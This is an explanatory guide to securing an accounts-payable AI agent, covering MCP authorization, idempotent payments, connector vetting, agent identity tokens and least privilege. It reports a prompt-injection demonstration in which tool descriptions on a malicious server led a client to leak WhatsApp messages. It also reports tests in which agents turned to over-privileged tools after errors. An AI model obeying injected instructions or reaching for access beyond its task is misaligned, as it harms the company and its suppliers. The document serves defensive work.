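When a server asks for more information, Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) lets the client get it from the user or from other sources. An answer therefore does not prove that a person responded, and a badly designed harness could let the model answer the question itself. The client may also have to return a block of data that the server uses to resume the work. If that data affects permissions or business decisions, the server must protect it against tampering. A client could still send the same answer twice, so the server needs a separate safeguard against acting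 on it twice.

#### The issuer check

The revision also tightens authorization, which is how a client gets permission to use a server. In OAuth, the common standard, an authorization server signs the user in and gives the client a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, the credential it sends with each request.

An agent that connects to many services may deal with many authorization servers, and an attacker who controls one of them can try a mix-up attack:

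1. An employee starts connecting the agent to a document-conversion service that the attacker runs. The client records the attacker's authorization server as the one it is dealing with.
2. The attacker's server redirects the employee's browser to the finance system's genuine sign-in page, and the employee signs in.
3. The genuine server returns a one-time code to the client.
4. The client sends the code to the attacker's server, because that is the server it recorded. The attacker can then exchange the code for access to the finance system.

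Lauber (2026) proposed the fix that the new version adopts. The genuine server includes its identity, called the issuer, when it returns the code. The client compares the issuer with the server it recorded in step 1, finds that they differ, and stops before sending the code. An older protection, PKCE, links the code to a secret that the client holds. According to a Model Context Protocol draft from July, PKCE does not prevent this attack by itself, because the client sends the secret to the attacker as well.

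The check works only if the genuine authorization server includes its identity, called the issuer, in its replies. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) recommends but does not require this, and clients have to check the issuer only when it is present. The maintainers expect a future version to require clients to reject replies without an issuer. Until then, the company should ask each vendor whether its authorization server supplies one.

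Other rules limit what an attacker can do with a stolen or misdirected credential. A client that has registered with one authorization server must not reuse that registration with another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires each MCP server to accept only tokens issued for it, and forbids the server from passing those tokens on to another application.

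Old and new versions will coexist for some time. The main software kits for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new version at launch, but each vendor still has to update its own connectors. The maintainers have promised to wait at least twelve months before removing features they are retiring.

### Retries that pay twice

If an agent sends a request to schedule a payment and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the agent cannot tell whether the request went through. Agents often handled this situation badly in Zhu and colleagues' tests. If one payment request in 200 timed out, the illustrative company would have ten payments a month with an unknown status.

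MCP does not solve this problem. The new version no longer redelivers replies after a broken connection, and to retry, a client must send a new request with a new ID. The payment service therefore cannot use the ID to tell a retry from a second payment. The NSA also warns that MCP does not enforce idempotency, the property that repeating an operation has no further effect.

The usual remedy is to give each payment a unique key, called an idempotency key. The company's code creates the key before the first attempt and sends the same one with every retry. If the payment service has already handled that key, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The company should derive the key from the invoice, for example from the supplier number, invoice number and instalment. If the model generated the key, another run of the agent on the same invoice might produce a different one.

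The payment service has to enforce the key. In slides for a conference of MCP developers, Munjal recommends saving the key and the effect of the operation in a single transaction, so that either both are saved or neither is. Otherwise the service could pay the supplier, crash before saving the key, and pay again on the retry.

Stripe's rules show the details that developers need to handle:

- Stripe keeps a key for at least 24 hours in the first version of its API (the second has a 30-day window). After that, a retry with the same key could create a second payment.
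- Sending the same key with different details produces an error. If the company pays $7,980 for 38 chairs and later owes $420 for the other two, the second payment needs its own key.
- If Stripe returns a server error with code 500, the operation may still have taken effect. The company should find out what happened before trying again with a new key.

If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, Stripe tells developers to stop retrying and check its records. The agent should pass these cases to a clerk. The key won't catch an invoice that a supplier sends again six weeks later, so the finance system should also refuse to pay a supplier twice for the same invoice number.

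Some operations can be designed so that repeating them does no harm. Munjal advises setting a value instead of adding to it. If an agent repeats the step that marks an invoice as paid, the invoice stays paid, but if it repeats the step that adds $8,400 to a supplier's total, the total is wrong. The duplicated loyalty points in CRM-Agent-Bench were this kind of error.

### Connectors that change after approval

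A company might approve a connector because its tools only read data, and a later update might then add a tool that changes supplier records. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. The server may notify clients of a change, but the notification does not ensure that anyone reviews the change. The NSA warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities without the user's approval.

The harness or gateway should therefore permit only the tools that the company has reviewed. It can keep a copy of each tool's name, description and inputs, and block any tool that is new or has changed until someone has reviewed it. If the company runs the connector itself, it can also stay on one version until it has tested the next, which it can't do with a connector the vendor hosts.

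A vendor can also change what a tool does without changing its description, and comparing descriptions would not detect that. A restricted credential is a stronger protection. If the finance system gives the connector read-only permission, the system will reject any change to a record. The accounts-payable agent has to record invoices, so the company could use one credential for lookups and another that permits only recording invoices.

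Labels on tools can't replace a restricted credential. An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or in contact with outside sources. In a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog, the maintainers stress that these labels are only hints and that the protocol doesn't enforce them. A server could put a read-only label on a tool that deletes files.

The developers of MCP disagreed about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, questioned how a client could use a label that it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the specification requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they trust the server. An unlabelled tool is assumed to be capable of destructive changes and unsafe to repeat.

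Labels from a vendor the company trusts are still useful for deciding when to ask for confirmation. The harness could let an approved lookup run automatically and show a warning before a deletion. But a mistaken label should not be enough to let a payment through.

### Malicious and compromised connectors

A harmful connector can work normally for a long time before it does damage. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a freely downloadable connector for sending email through the Postmark service, had begun secretly copying every message to an outside address in its 16th version. The first 15 had worked as expected. Postmark had not published the connector, despite its name. In the accounts-payable case, a connector like this would give the attacker every email the agent sent to suppliers.

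A firewall might not have stopped the copies, because they went out through the legitimate mail service. A better check would compare the recipients in that service's log with those the agent specified. Reviewing the code of each new version before installing it would also have revealed the change.

A malicious connector can also misuse a trustworthy one. The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected an MCP client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. Instructions in the malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to expose WhatsApp messages without the user's approval. The descriptions were harmless at installation and changed after the second use. An attacker can also hide instructions in the emails and other data that an agent reads.

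The company can reduce this risk by giving the accounts-payable agent only the connectors it needs. A document-conversion service that reads invoices should not run in the same session as the payment tool, because its output could influence a payment. The company could convert the documents separately, check the fields it needs, and pass on only those.

If two connectors both offer a tool called "search", some clients may call the wrong one. Adding the connector's name to each tool's name prevents this, but the company should choose the connector names itself, because two servers can declare the same name.

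Attackers may also target the software that developers use with connectors. MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, had a flaw, CVE-2025-49596, that let attackers run their own code by sending it crafted messages. Version 0.14.1 fixed it. A company that reviews its connectors should also check the tools its developers use to build and test them.

The NSA advises companies to choose connectors from maintained projects where possible, and to apply their strictest code review to any connector they plan to use. The MCP project's documentation lists many popular servers that no one actively maintains. A company that depends on one of them would have to find and fix security flaws itself.

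### Leaks between customers of one service

Many vendors run a single MCP service for all their customers, so a programming error can show one customer's data to another even if nobody attacks the service. In June 2025, the work-management company Asana took its MCP server offline after finding a bug that could have exposed data to users in other organisations.

Removing protocol sessions does not prevent this kind of leak. If a connector returns a payment batch number and accepts it in later calls, the server still has to check each time that the caller is allowed to see that batch. Otherwise, someone who obtained another customer's batch number could use it to see that customer's payments. The specification recommends this check wherever callers have to sign in.

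Stored results can also leak data. The new version lets a server mark certain results, including documents and other data the client reads from it, as "public" or "private" to control whether shared systems may keep copies. If the vendor marked a customer's data "public" by mistake, a shared system might give it to someone else.

The company usually cannot inspect a vendor's code, but it can test for obvious errors. It can create a record in one test account and try to open it from a second account belonging to a different organisation, using the record's real identifier. It should also ask the vendor how it separates customers' data and how quickly it would report a leak. Neither step rules out a rarer bug, so the company should give the connector access only to the records the agent needs.

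### Keeping an inventory of approved connectors

The company needs a list of the connectors its agents may use, and the harness or gateway should block all others. Each entry should name the publisher, the version, the person responsible and the agents that use the connector. It should also record the permitted tools with their saved descriptions, the credential's permissions, the data involved and how to switch the connector off. The list should also cover direct API tools and the accounts agents use to operate software through its screens, since they carry many of the same risks.

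For the accounts-payable agent, the main part of the list might look like this:

| Connection | Permitted operations | Credential's access | Routine review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP connector for the mailbox | Read message, draft email to supplier | The shared invoice mailbox only | Every six months |
| MCP connector for the finance system | Look up supplier, order and receipt; record invoice; refer to clerk | Read access to those records, plus a separate credential for recording invoices and opening tasks | Every six months |
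| API tool for the payment service | Check payment status; schedule payment if the company's trial supports it | Status checks at first, then payments for approved invoices only | Every three months |

These intervals are only a starting point. A new version, a changed tool description, a request for wider permissions or a new owner should prompt an immediate review. So should a security warning or a plan to let another agent use the connector. The last case is easy to overlook, but a connector that is safe for an agent that only reads invoices may be unsafe for one that can also send email outside the company.

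The NSA suggests using the MCP Registry service to make approved servers available inside an organisation. The Center for Internet Security's *Securing the Integration Protocol* announces a guide that applies the center's widely used security controls to MCP, which should help companies that already follow them. Anthropic lets administrators approve a connector once and make it available to selected groups of employees through their company's existing sign-in system. Central approval makes it easier to keep the inventory accurate, but the company still has to look for connectors that employees have installed on their own computers.

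## Giving the agent its own identity and credentials

Every connection in the inventory needs a credential, and the quickest way to supply one is to let the agent use a clerk's login. The finance system would then record every invoice the agent entered as the clerk's work. If a supplier's bank details changed overnight, the log would show the clerk's name, and an investigator could not tell from it whether the clerk, the agent or a thief with the password had made the change.

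### Borrowed logins and long-lived keys

People now commonly hand their own credentials to agents, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments on the institute's concept paper. Members of the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, report in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) that private equity firms let AI assistants read email and files with partners' credentials while investigating possible acquisitions. They also report that insurance companies have agents that decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These examples show that the practice has reached high-stakes work, but the response includes no counts to show how common it is.

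Letting an agent use a clerk's login also weakens the company's other defences. Software that looks for hijacked accounts relies on each account having one user with fairly steady habits. An agent working through hundreds of invoices might set off an alert, and if the company made alerts less sensitive for the clerk's account, it could miss a real thief.

Running the agent on an employee's computer, under the employee's account, causes similar problems. NIST points out that the agent can then impersonate the employee and use all of their access, and that this setup encourages people to keep keys in local files. A clerk's account might open personnel files or a private mailbox, which the agent doesn't need for matching invoices. NIST suggests confining local agents to a sandbox or a hardened harness. The accounts-payable agent can run on a server under its own account instead of on a clerk's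 laptop.

An API key at least separates the agent from the employee, but anyone who copies the key can use it. Stripe's restricted keys carry only selected permissions, so NIST is too sweeping when it describes API keys as giving broad access with no finer limits. But a thief can use a restricted key just as easily. Most access tokens have the same weakness. Specialists call them bearer tokens because a service accepts them from anyone who presents them.

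An expiry time limits how long a thief can use a stolen access token. Members of the OpenID Foundation have seen companies store four-month tokens for their agents, but the foundation recommends tokens that last minutes for most operations. A thief who copies a token at a random point in its life can use it for half that life on average, which is two months for a four-month token and two and a half minutes for a five-minute one. But many programs also hold a refresh token, which they use to obtain new access tokens, and a thief who steals that too may be able to keep obtaining them.

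### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy data from many companies at once. The tokens came from Drift, an AI chatbot sold by Salesloft that businesses put on their websites to find sales leads. Drift held the tokens because customers had connected it to their Salesforce records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

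The attackers copied data from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They exported customer accounts, user details and support cases, then searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Google's analysts knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The attackers had written a program to repeat the theft at each one.

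Salesforce's core platform answered the requests because they came with valid tokens, not because the attack exploited a flaw in the platform. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. Joshua Wright, a security specialist quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), had warned two months earlier that attacks with legitimate tokens often go unnoticed because the attacker uses only access the account already has.

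Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also took tokens for hundreds of services besides Salesforce that customers could connect to Salesloft, including Slack and Microsoft Azure. They used tokens for Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. They could reach only mailboxes that customers had specifically connected, which is a good reason to connect the accounts-payable agent only to the invoice mailbox. The company should also keep passwords for supplier portals out of that mailbox, since the attackers were looking for such credentials.

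In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. The best protection is to leave an attacker as little as possible to copy, which the arrangement below is designed to do.

### From a registered identity to a short-lived token

#### Registering the agent

The company first creates an entry for the agent in the directory that holds its employees' accounts. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, describes an invoice-processing agent much like the illustrative one. That agent's entry lists its version, environment, capability and level of risk. The entry should also name a person responsible for the agent.

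The coalition recommends a lasting identity for the agent and a separate one for each running copy. If the company runs two copies at month end and one starts recording invoices twice, staff can tell from the log which copy is at fault. A record of the model and code versions lets the company connect a series of errors to an update.

#### Proving which program is running

Another program could use the agent's name in the directory, so the agent needs a way to prove its identity. The company could give it a password, but someone could copy the password. Workload identity avoids this by identifying a program from what it is and where it runs.

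Booth and colleagues list SPIFFE, a standard for such identities, and SPIRE, software that implements it, among the technologies that NIST may use in a demonstration project. SPIRE works roughly as follows:

1. An administrator registers the properties of the approved program, such as the container image it runs from and the machines it may run on.
2. When the program starts, a SPIRE component on the same machine asks the operating system or container platform about it.
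3. If the answers match the registered properties, SPIRE issues a signed document that names the program, for example `spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent`.
4. The document expires after a short time, and SPIRE replaces it automatically.

This shows that the approved harness is running in the approved place, but it doesn't show whether the model will choose sensible actions. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that high-risk agents also prove which code and model version they have loaded, because someone could swap the model while the agent kept its credentials. A company whose model runs on a provider's servers can check its own harness this way, but it has to rely on the provider to check the model.

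#### Getting the user's permission

Suppose a clerk, Maria Lopez, opens the task about the missing office chairs. She confirms that only 38 arrived and asks the agent to record the invoice at $7,980. The agent needs her permission to act for her, so she signs in on the company's usual page and approves limited access through OAuth. The agent then receives a token without seeing her password.

A careless design can undo this protection. NIST warns that an agent could ask for a user's password through MCP's feature for questioning users, which would let it impersonate the user. Requesting sensitive information this way goes against MCP's own guidance. The harness should block any such request, and clerks should know that the agent never needs their passwords.

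#### Exchanging the grant for a narrower token

Maria's grant may cover several applications, so the agent should not send the same token to all of them. Instead, it uses OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) to get a narrower one. It sends the company's authorization server Maria's token and the document that proves the agent's identity, and specifies the service and operations it needs.

The server checks the two credentials and whether this agent may act for Maria. It then returns a token that works at one service for a few minutes. The token should permit only actions that Maria and the agent are each allowed to take. If Maria can edit suppliers but the agent cannot, the token must not let the agent edit them.

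The harness stores the token and attaches it to each request. The model doesn't need access to the token, so a malicious email cannot make the model reveal it.

#### Making a stolen token useless

Even a five-minute token is worth stealing if an automated program can use it at once. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key that the agent keeps:

1. The agent creates a private key and a matching public key.
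2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each later request, the agent signs a short statement containing the type of request, the service's address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and confirms that the key matches the fingerprint in the token.

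A thief who has only the token cannot sign the statement, so the service rejects the request. If the connected services had required DPoP, the Drift tokens alone would have been useless. DPoP would not have helped if the intruders had also copied the private keys. The OpenID Foundation therefore recommends keeping agents' secrets in protected hardware, where a program can use a key but not copy it.

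DPoP's signed statement also does not cover the contents of the request, so the service cannot tell from it whether someone changed an amount on the way. A thief who captures both the token and a recent statement might reuse them at the same address, unless the service rejects statements with repeated numbers. An attacker who manipulates the agent through a malicious invoice does not need to steal anything, because the agent will sign the attacker's request with its own key.

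### What the token contains

The finance connector might receive this token when the agent records Maria's invoice:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "maria.lopez@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://example.com/ns/agents/roles/invoice-agent"
  },
  "aud": "https://finance.example.com/mcp",
  "scope": "invoices:record",
  "iat": 1796634000,
  "exp": 1796634300,
  "cnf": {
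    "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-agents-public-key"
  }
}
```

| Field | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Issuer of the token | The company's authorization server |
| `sub` | Person whose authority the agent uses | Maria |
| `act.sub` | Program that acts for that person | The invoice agent |
| `aud` | The only service that should accept the token | The finance connector |
| `scope` | Permitted operations | Recording invoices |
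| `iat` and `exp` | Times of issue and expiry, in seconds since 1970 | Five minutes apart |
| `cnf.jkt` | Fingerprint of the key needed to use the token | The agent's public key |

The authorization server signs the token, so the agent cannot replace Maria's name with her manager's. The separate `sub` and `act` fields let the log show that the agent recorded the invoice on Maria's behalf, but only if the finance system reads both. Many older applications record only one user per change, and one that reads only `sub` would log the entry as Maria's own work. The company should check the log with a test entry before relying on it.

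This scope still lets the agent record any invoice during those five minutes. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can limit a token to details such as a particular amount or supplier.

Some applications accept only a username and password, or one fixed key. The company can still create an account for the agent alone, with as few permissions as possible, and have a gateway add the credential to approved requests so that the agent never holds it. The log will then at least distinguish the agent's work from the clerks'. The Coalition for Secure AI's plan for adopting agent identity starts with similar steps: finding and registering every agent, ending the use of shared accounts, and keeping a log that nobody can alter. A company can do most of that before its vendors support any of the newer standards.

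### The user's authority or the agent's own

Most of the accounts-payable agent's work starts when an email arrives, often with no clerk present. For this work, the agent can request a token in its own name. That token identifies the agent in its `sub` field and has no `act` field.

| | User's authority | Agent's own authority |
|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | The user and the agent | The agent |
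| Limit on access | What the user may do and has allowed the agent to do | What the company has allowed the agent to do |
| Suitable work | A person asks for a particular job | The agent works through a queue unattended |
| Typical failure | The agent gets powers that the user has for other jobs | People who can influence the agent make use of its powers |

If an agent did unattended work under the authority of Maria, a clerk, the company would have to keep her permission active overnight, and the finance system's log would show that she had authorised hundreds of entries she had never seen. The process could also stop when she left the company and lost her account.

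Letting an agent act under an employee's authority could also interfere with the separation of duties. Finance departments usually require one person to record an invoice and another to approve the payment. If the agent recorded all 2,000 invoices under Maria's authority, a system that enforced this rule would stop her from approving any of them. A system that checked only the `act` field might treat her and the agent as separate people and let her approve invoices that she had told the agent to record.

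An agent with its own authority can do a lot of harm if that authority is too broad. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that runs under an existing service account (an account for software) with wide procurement permissions. Within two weeks, it has placed orders without competition, renewed contracts at outdated prices and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has a login separate from any employee's, but nobody has named a sponsor for it or limited its powers to the job.

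An agent that acts on its own authority can also give employees access they don't otherwise have. Suppose a sales assistant who isn't allowed to see suppliers' bank details asks the agent for them. If the agent looks them up on its own authority, the finance system returns them because the agent is allowed to see them. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. The agent should use the sales assistant's authority for that request, so that the finance system refuses it.

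Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several people within one task. If three managers each ask about their own department's invoices, the harness must keep their tokens separate. Otherwise, it might use one manager's access to answer another's question.

The example company needs both kinds of authority. The agent can read the mailbox, look up orders and record routine invoices in its own name. When Maria asks it to handle an exception, it should act under her authority. A sample rule from the Coalition for Secure AI goes further for payments, requiring both an approved agent and a user who works as an accounts-payable analyst. Under that rule, someone who stole the agent's credential could not schedule a payment without a valid grant from an analyst.

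### Consent that the company manages

With OAuth, each employee normally has to approve each connection. Employees may not know whether an application is trustworthy, and attackers exploit this. Krebs on Security describes a separate campaign in 2025 in which callers persuaded people to connect a malicious application to their organisation's Salesforce account. The campaign led to data breaches and extortion attempts at several companies, including Adidas, Allianz Life and Qantas.

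The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, an emerging standard that builds on OAuth, moves the decision to the company. A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is a common format for signed tokens like Maria's. The process has four steps:

1. Maria signs in to the agent through the company's identity provider, the service that handles sign-in for its applications. The provider gives the agent a signed statement of who she is.
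2. The agent sends the statement back to the identity provider and asks for access to the finance system.
3. The provider checks the company's rules. If an administrator has approved this agent for the finance system and for Maria's group, the provider issues a short-lived grant addressed to the finance system's authorization server.
4. That authorization server verifies the grant, applies its own rules and issues an access token.

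Maria sees no consent screen for the finance system, and the administrator can see and change the approved connections in one place. A caller could not persuade Maria to add a malicious application this way, because the provider would not issue the grant. The company also has to turn off the ordinary consent screens, or the caller could use those instead.

Both applications must support the standard and trust the same identity provider, so it suits a company's own software better than connections to suppliers' software. It also needs a signed-in user to start, so it does not cover the agent's overnight work. The main danger is that an administrator approves too much. A careless approval for the whole finance department exposes everything its members can see, far more than an employee's mistake usually would.

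### Does identity settle the question of authority?

NIST thinks companies should build agent identity on the standards they already have. In an August post, it argues that shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive permissions are old problems, and that OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards already provide the essentials, though it accepts that they will have to develop. The Coalition for Secure AI agrees, and advises against building a separate identity system for agents.

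Critics reply that a system can identify an agent perfectly and still let it do something nobody authorised. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that the identity layer now taking shape on the web will let a site identify an agent but won't determine whether the site should let it in. David Forbes of Block Vector Technologies, in a comment on NIST's post, argues that a system should establish authority for each consequential action before it happens, and block the action if it cannot. Another commenter objects that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access.

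The two sides are closer than they sound. NIST does not treat identity as sufficient, and says that moving to modern protocols alone will not fix overly broad access. They mainly disagree about whether existing standards can specify precisely enough what an agent is allowed to do.

In OpenAI's example, the invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription passes every technical check. A token that permitted payment only for a named invoice with a matching purchase order would have stopped the renewal, and existing standards can express that restriction, but someone would have had to think of it in advance. Companies use agents partly because they cannot predict every case. One of the open questions Booth and colleagues list is how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

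NIST's argument is more convincing for routine invoices, because software can check the supplier, amount, purchase order and bank account, and the standards can represent all of these. The critics' case is stronger for agents with loosely defined jobs, such as "keep the office supplied", because whether an action is authorised depends on what the manager meant.

How agents should identify themselves to other companies' software is less settled. OAuth lets a service verify which issuer signed a token, but the OpenID Foundation points out that it does not tell the service which issuers to trust, and proposes its own OpenID Federation standard for this. A commenter from Hushmesh argues that agents working across organisations need an entirely new foundation. Both have an interest in which approach is adopted, as do several other commenters who are developing their own products. McConvey (2026),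 in *Agents are going rogue, and it's up to the identity sector*, reports that other identity organisations, including the FIDO Alliance, are working on verifiable trust and human approval to close the gap between who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

So far the dispute rests on arguments and examples, with little direct testing. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and now plans a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorization for agents. The most useful demonstration would include a case like the subscription renewal.

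## Deciding what the agent may do

Once the finance system can verify that a request comes from the accounts-payable agent, the company has to decide which requests the system should accept. The usual rule is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access their task needs.

### Why an employee's permissions are too broad

The easiest way to set an agent's permissions is to copy those of an employee who does the same work, but most employees have far more access than they use. The *Least Privilege Research Report 2026*, by the authorization vendor Oso and the data-security company Cyera, examined 3.6 billion permissions held by 2.4 million workers and found that the workers didn't use 96% of them over 90 days.

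Oso counts a permission as one action on one type of record, so someone who may read 500 sales opportunities and opens one has still used that permission. Oso's figure depends heavily on people who never open an application. In most applications, only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and those who did used 17% of their permissions. For a clerk who works in the finance system every day, 17% is the better comparison.

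Both companies sell products that address the problem, and Oso acknowledges that its data come from companies that already invest in managing access. Microsoft's earlier *2024 State of Multicloud Security Risk Report* similarly found that its customers' cloud accounts used 2% of their permissions in 2023, and classed half of the permissions as high-risk.

Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) argues that companies could revoke unused access without anyone noticing. This probably goes too far, since measuring use over 90 days can miss yearly work such as closing the annual accounts. But the amount of unused access is a good reason not to copy an employee's account for an agent. In Salesforce, for example, the "Modify All Data" permission lets its holder read, change and delete every record, and Cyera found that many companies had given it to more people than they intended.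 An agent with a copy of an employee's account could use this permission even if the employee never does.

### How agents choose between tools

Oso also states that agents routinely test everything they can do, but it offers examples rather than measurements. Controlled tests support the narrower claim that agents often use a more powerful tool than they need, especially after something fails.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave agents 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job. Three of the six had more power than the task required. To answer a question about a calendar, for instance, an agent might use a tool that reads the calendar or one that also opens emails and files. The first call to each of the three less powerful tools returned a temporary error.

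Six of the eleven models turned to a more powerful tool in over 30% of tasks before trying all the ordinary ones. On business tasks, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 61.8% for the small model Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.2 turned to a powerful tool immediately in only 5 of the 544 tasks, but after trying one ordinary tool in 13 and after trying two in 35.

Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same tasks on eight models and added a label to each tool. In one task, the agent had to change an employee's manager. The normal HR tool carried the label "write, cost 3/10", and a tool that edited the database directly, skipping the usual checks, carried "administer, cost 8/10".

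| Qwen3.5-397B | No help | Labels | Labels and an instruction to use the least power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | 38.4% | 19.1% | 2.9% |
| Used a powerful tool at any point | 77.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% |
| Completed the task without one | 18.8% | 21.5% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, this model usually tried the ordinary tools first and then used a powerful one, although every ordinary tool would have worked on a second attempt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seldom used the powerful tools but completed only 19.9% of tasks without help, mainly because it stopped and reported errors instead of retrying. In accounts payable, stopping would mean more work for the clerks, but it is much safer than editing the database.

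Neither study tested today's leading models, which may do better. *FORTIS* (2026) found a similar tendency across model families in ordinary use, with some models using a stronger tool because an optional feature was missing. A company can avoid the problem by not giving the agent the stronger tool. If the accounts-payable agent has no tool for writing directly to the finance database, it cannot resort to one when the normal tool times out.

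### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide to agent security uses three measures to compare deployments.

| Measure | Definition | For the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach | The invoice mailbox, supplier and order records, the payment service and suppliers' email addresses |
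| Blast radius | The harm still possible after all enforced controls | Wrong entries, leaked supplier data and wrong payments within the limits |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision | Every payment it could make before a person or a separate check stops it |

Only enforced controls limit the damage an agent can do. An instruction such as "never pay an unfamiliar supplier" may improve the agent's behaviour, but it does not limit the damage, because the agent can ignore it.

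Giving an agent read access can also do harm. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval before it sends a reply limits what goes out by email, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them some other way.

### A payment that every check allows

In OpenAI's example of the invoice agent that renews a document-signing subscription, every component correctly allows the payment, but none checks whether renewing contracts is part of the agent's job. Requiring a matching purchase order would stop the renewal, as long as the agent cannot create orders. The rule would fail if last year's order were still open, so each order also needs an end date.

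A limit on payments may also take effect too late, because many subscriptions renew when someone clicks "accept" on the supplier's website, before the invoice arrives. The agent should therefore have no access to suppliers' websites, or access only to pages where it cannot accept terms.

### Writing the permission set

Role-based access control attaches permissions to roles, then assigns the roles to people or programs. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft recommends building agents' roles around the smallest meaningful tasks instead of teams. An existing "accounts-payable clerk" role would be too broad for the agent if it also allowed creating suppliers. Microsoft also recommends limiting each role by resource, data and operation, and giving the agent a fixed list of approved tools.

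The agent's nine tools could fall into four roles:

| Role | Tools | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice reader | Read message; look up supplier, purchase order and goods receipt; check payment status | The invoice mailbox and records of current suppliers; no bulk export |
| Invoice recorder | Record invoice; refer to clerk | New entries only, up to the amount on the matched order |
| Correspondent | Email supplier | Drafts only, to the address in the supplier's record |
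| Payment scheduler | Schedule payment | Matched invoices up to $5,000, 20 an hour, to approved accounts only |

The company would leave the payment role switched off until its own trial supported using it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This stricter advice would rule out the payment role for now.

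#### Limiting the amount and the destination

An ordinary OAuth scope, such as `payments:schedule`, does not specify how much the agent may pay or to whom. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) defines a field, `authorization_details`, that can specify both.

The $7,980 for 38 office chairs is above the agent's $5,000 limit, so the agent needs a one-off grant. Maria recorded the invoice, so someone else should approve the payment. The resulting token could contain:

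```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "https://finance.example.com/supplier_payment",
      "actions": ["schedule"],
      "locations": ["https://payments.example.com"],
      "identifier": "INV-20417",
      "instructedAmount": {
        "currency": "USD",
        "amount": "7980.00"
      },
      "creditorAccount": {
        "reference": "supplier-318-account-1"
      }
    }
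  ]
}
```

This allows the agent to schedule payment of one amount for one invoice to one account. The entry refers to the supplier's account without giving its number, because systems that relay a token can often read its contents. The company has to define a format like this itself, and the payment service has to support it.

An entry can grant more access than its author intended. If it lists several actions and several types of data, the token allows every combination. A developer who wants the agent to read supplier records and write invoices might put "read", "write", "suppliers" and "invoices" in one entry, which would also let the agent change suppliers' bank details. Two separate entries, one for reading suppliers and one for writing invoices, prevent this.

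The standard also requires the authorization server to refuse an entry that contains an unknown field. If a developer misspells the name of the amount field, the request fails instead of producing a token with no limit. But stating an amount does not limit the token to one use, so the payment service still has to check whether it has already paid the invoice.

#### Keeping permissions from growing

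Microsoft describes a common way that an agent's permissions expand. A team gives the agent a read-only role, then decides that it should also fix the problems it finds. Instead of designing a new role, the team grants broader access than the agent needs and never revisits the decision. Microsoft recommends a permanent role with few permissions, plus temporary ones that expire automatically.

Limits can also be too tight. OpenAI warns that if controls make legitimate work difficult, people may turn to less controlled software. When the payment service blocks an invoice, it should show the clerk which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception.

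### Where to enforce the limits

A gateway can check each request before it reaches the payment service. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made such checks generally available in March 2026, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy Reaches General Availability*. The AWS gateway compares each request's user, tool and inputs with written rules.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes an example rule as letting only a user called John process refunds, up to and including $500. But the rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. That error is harmless, but a similar one could let through a payment the company meant to block. The company should test each rule just below, at and just above its limit.

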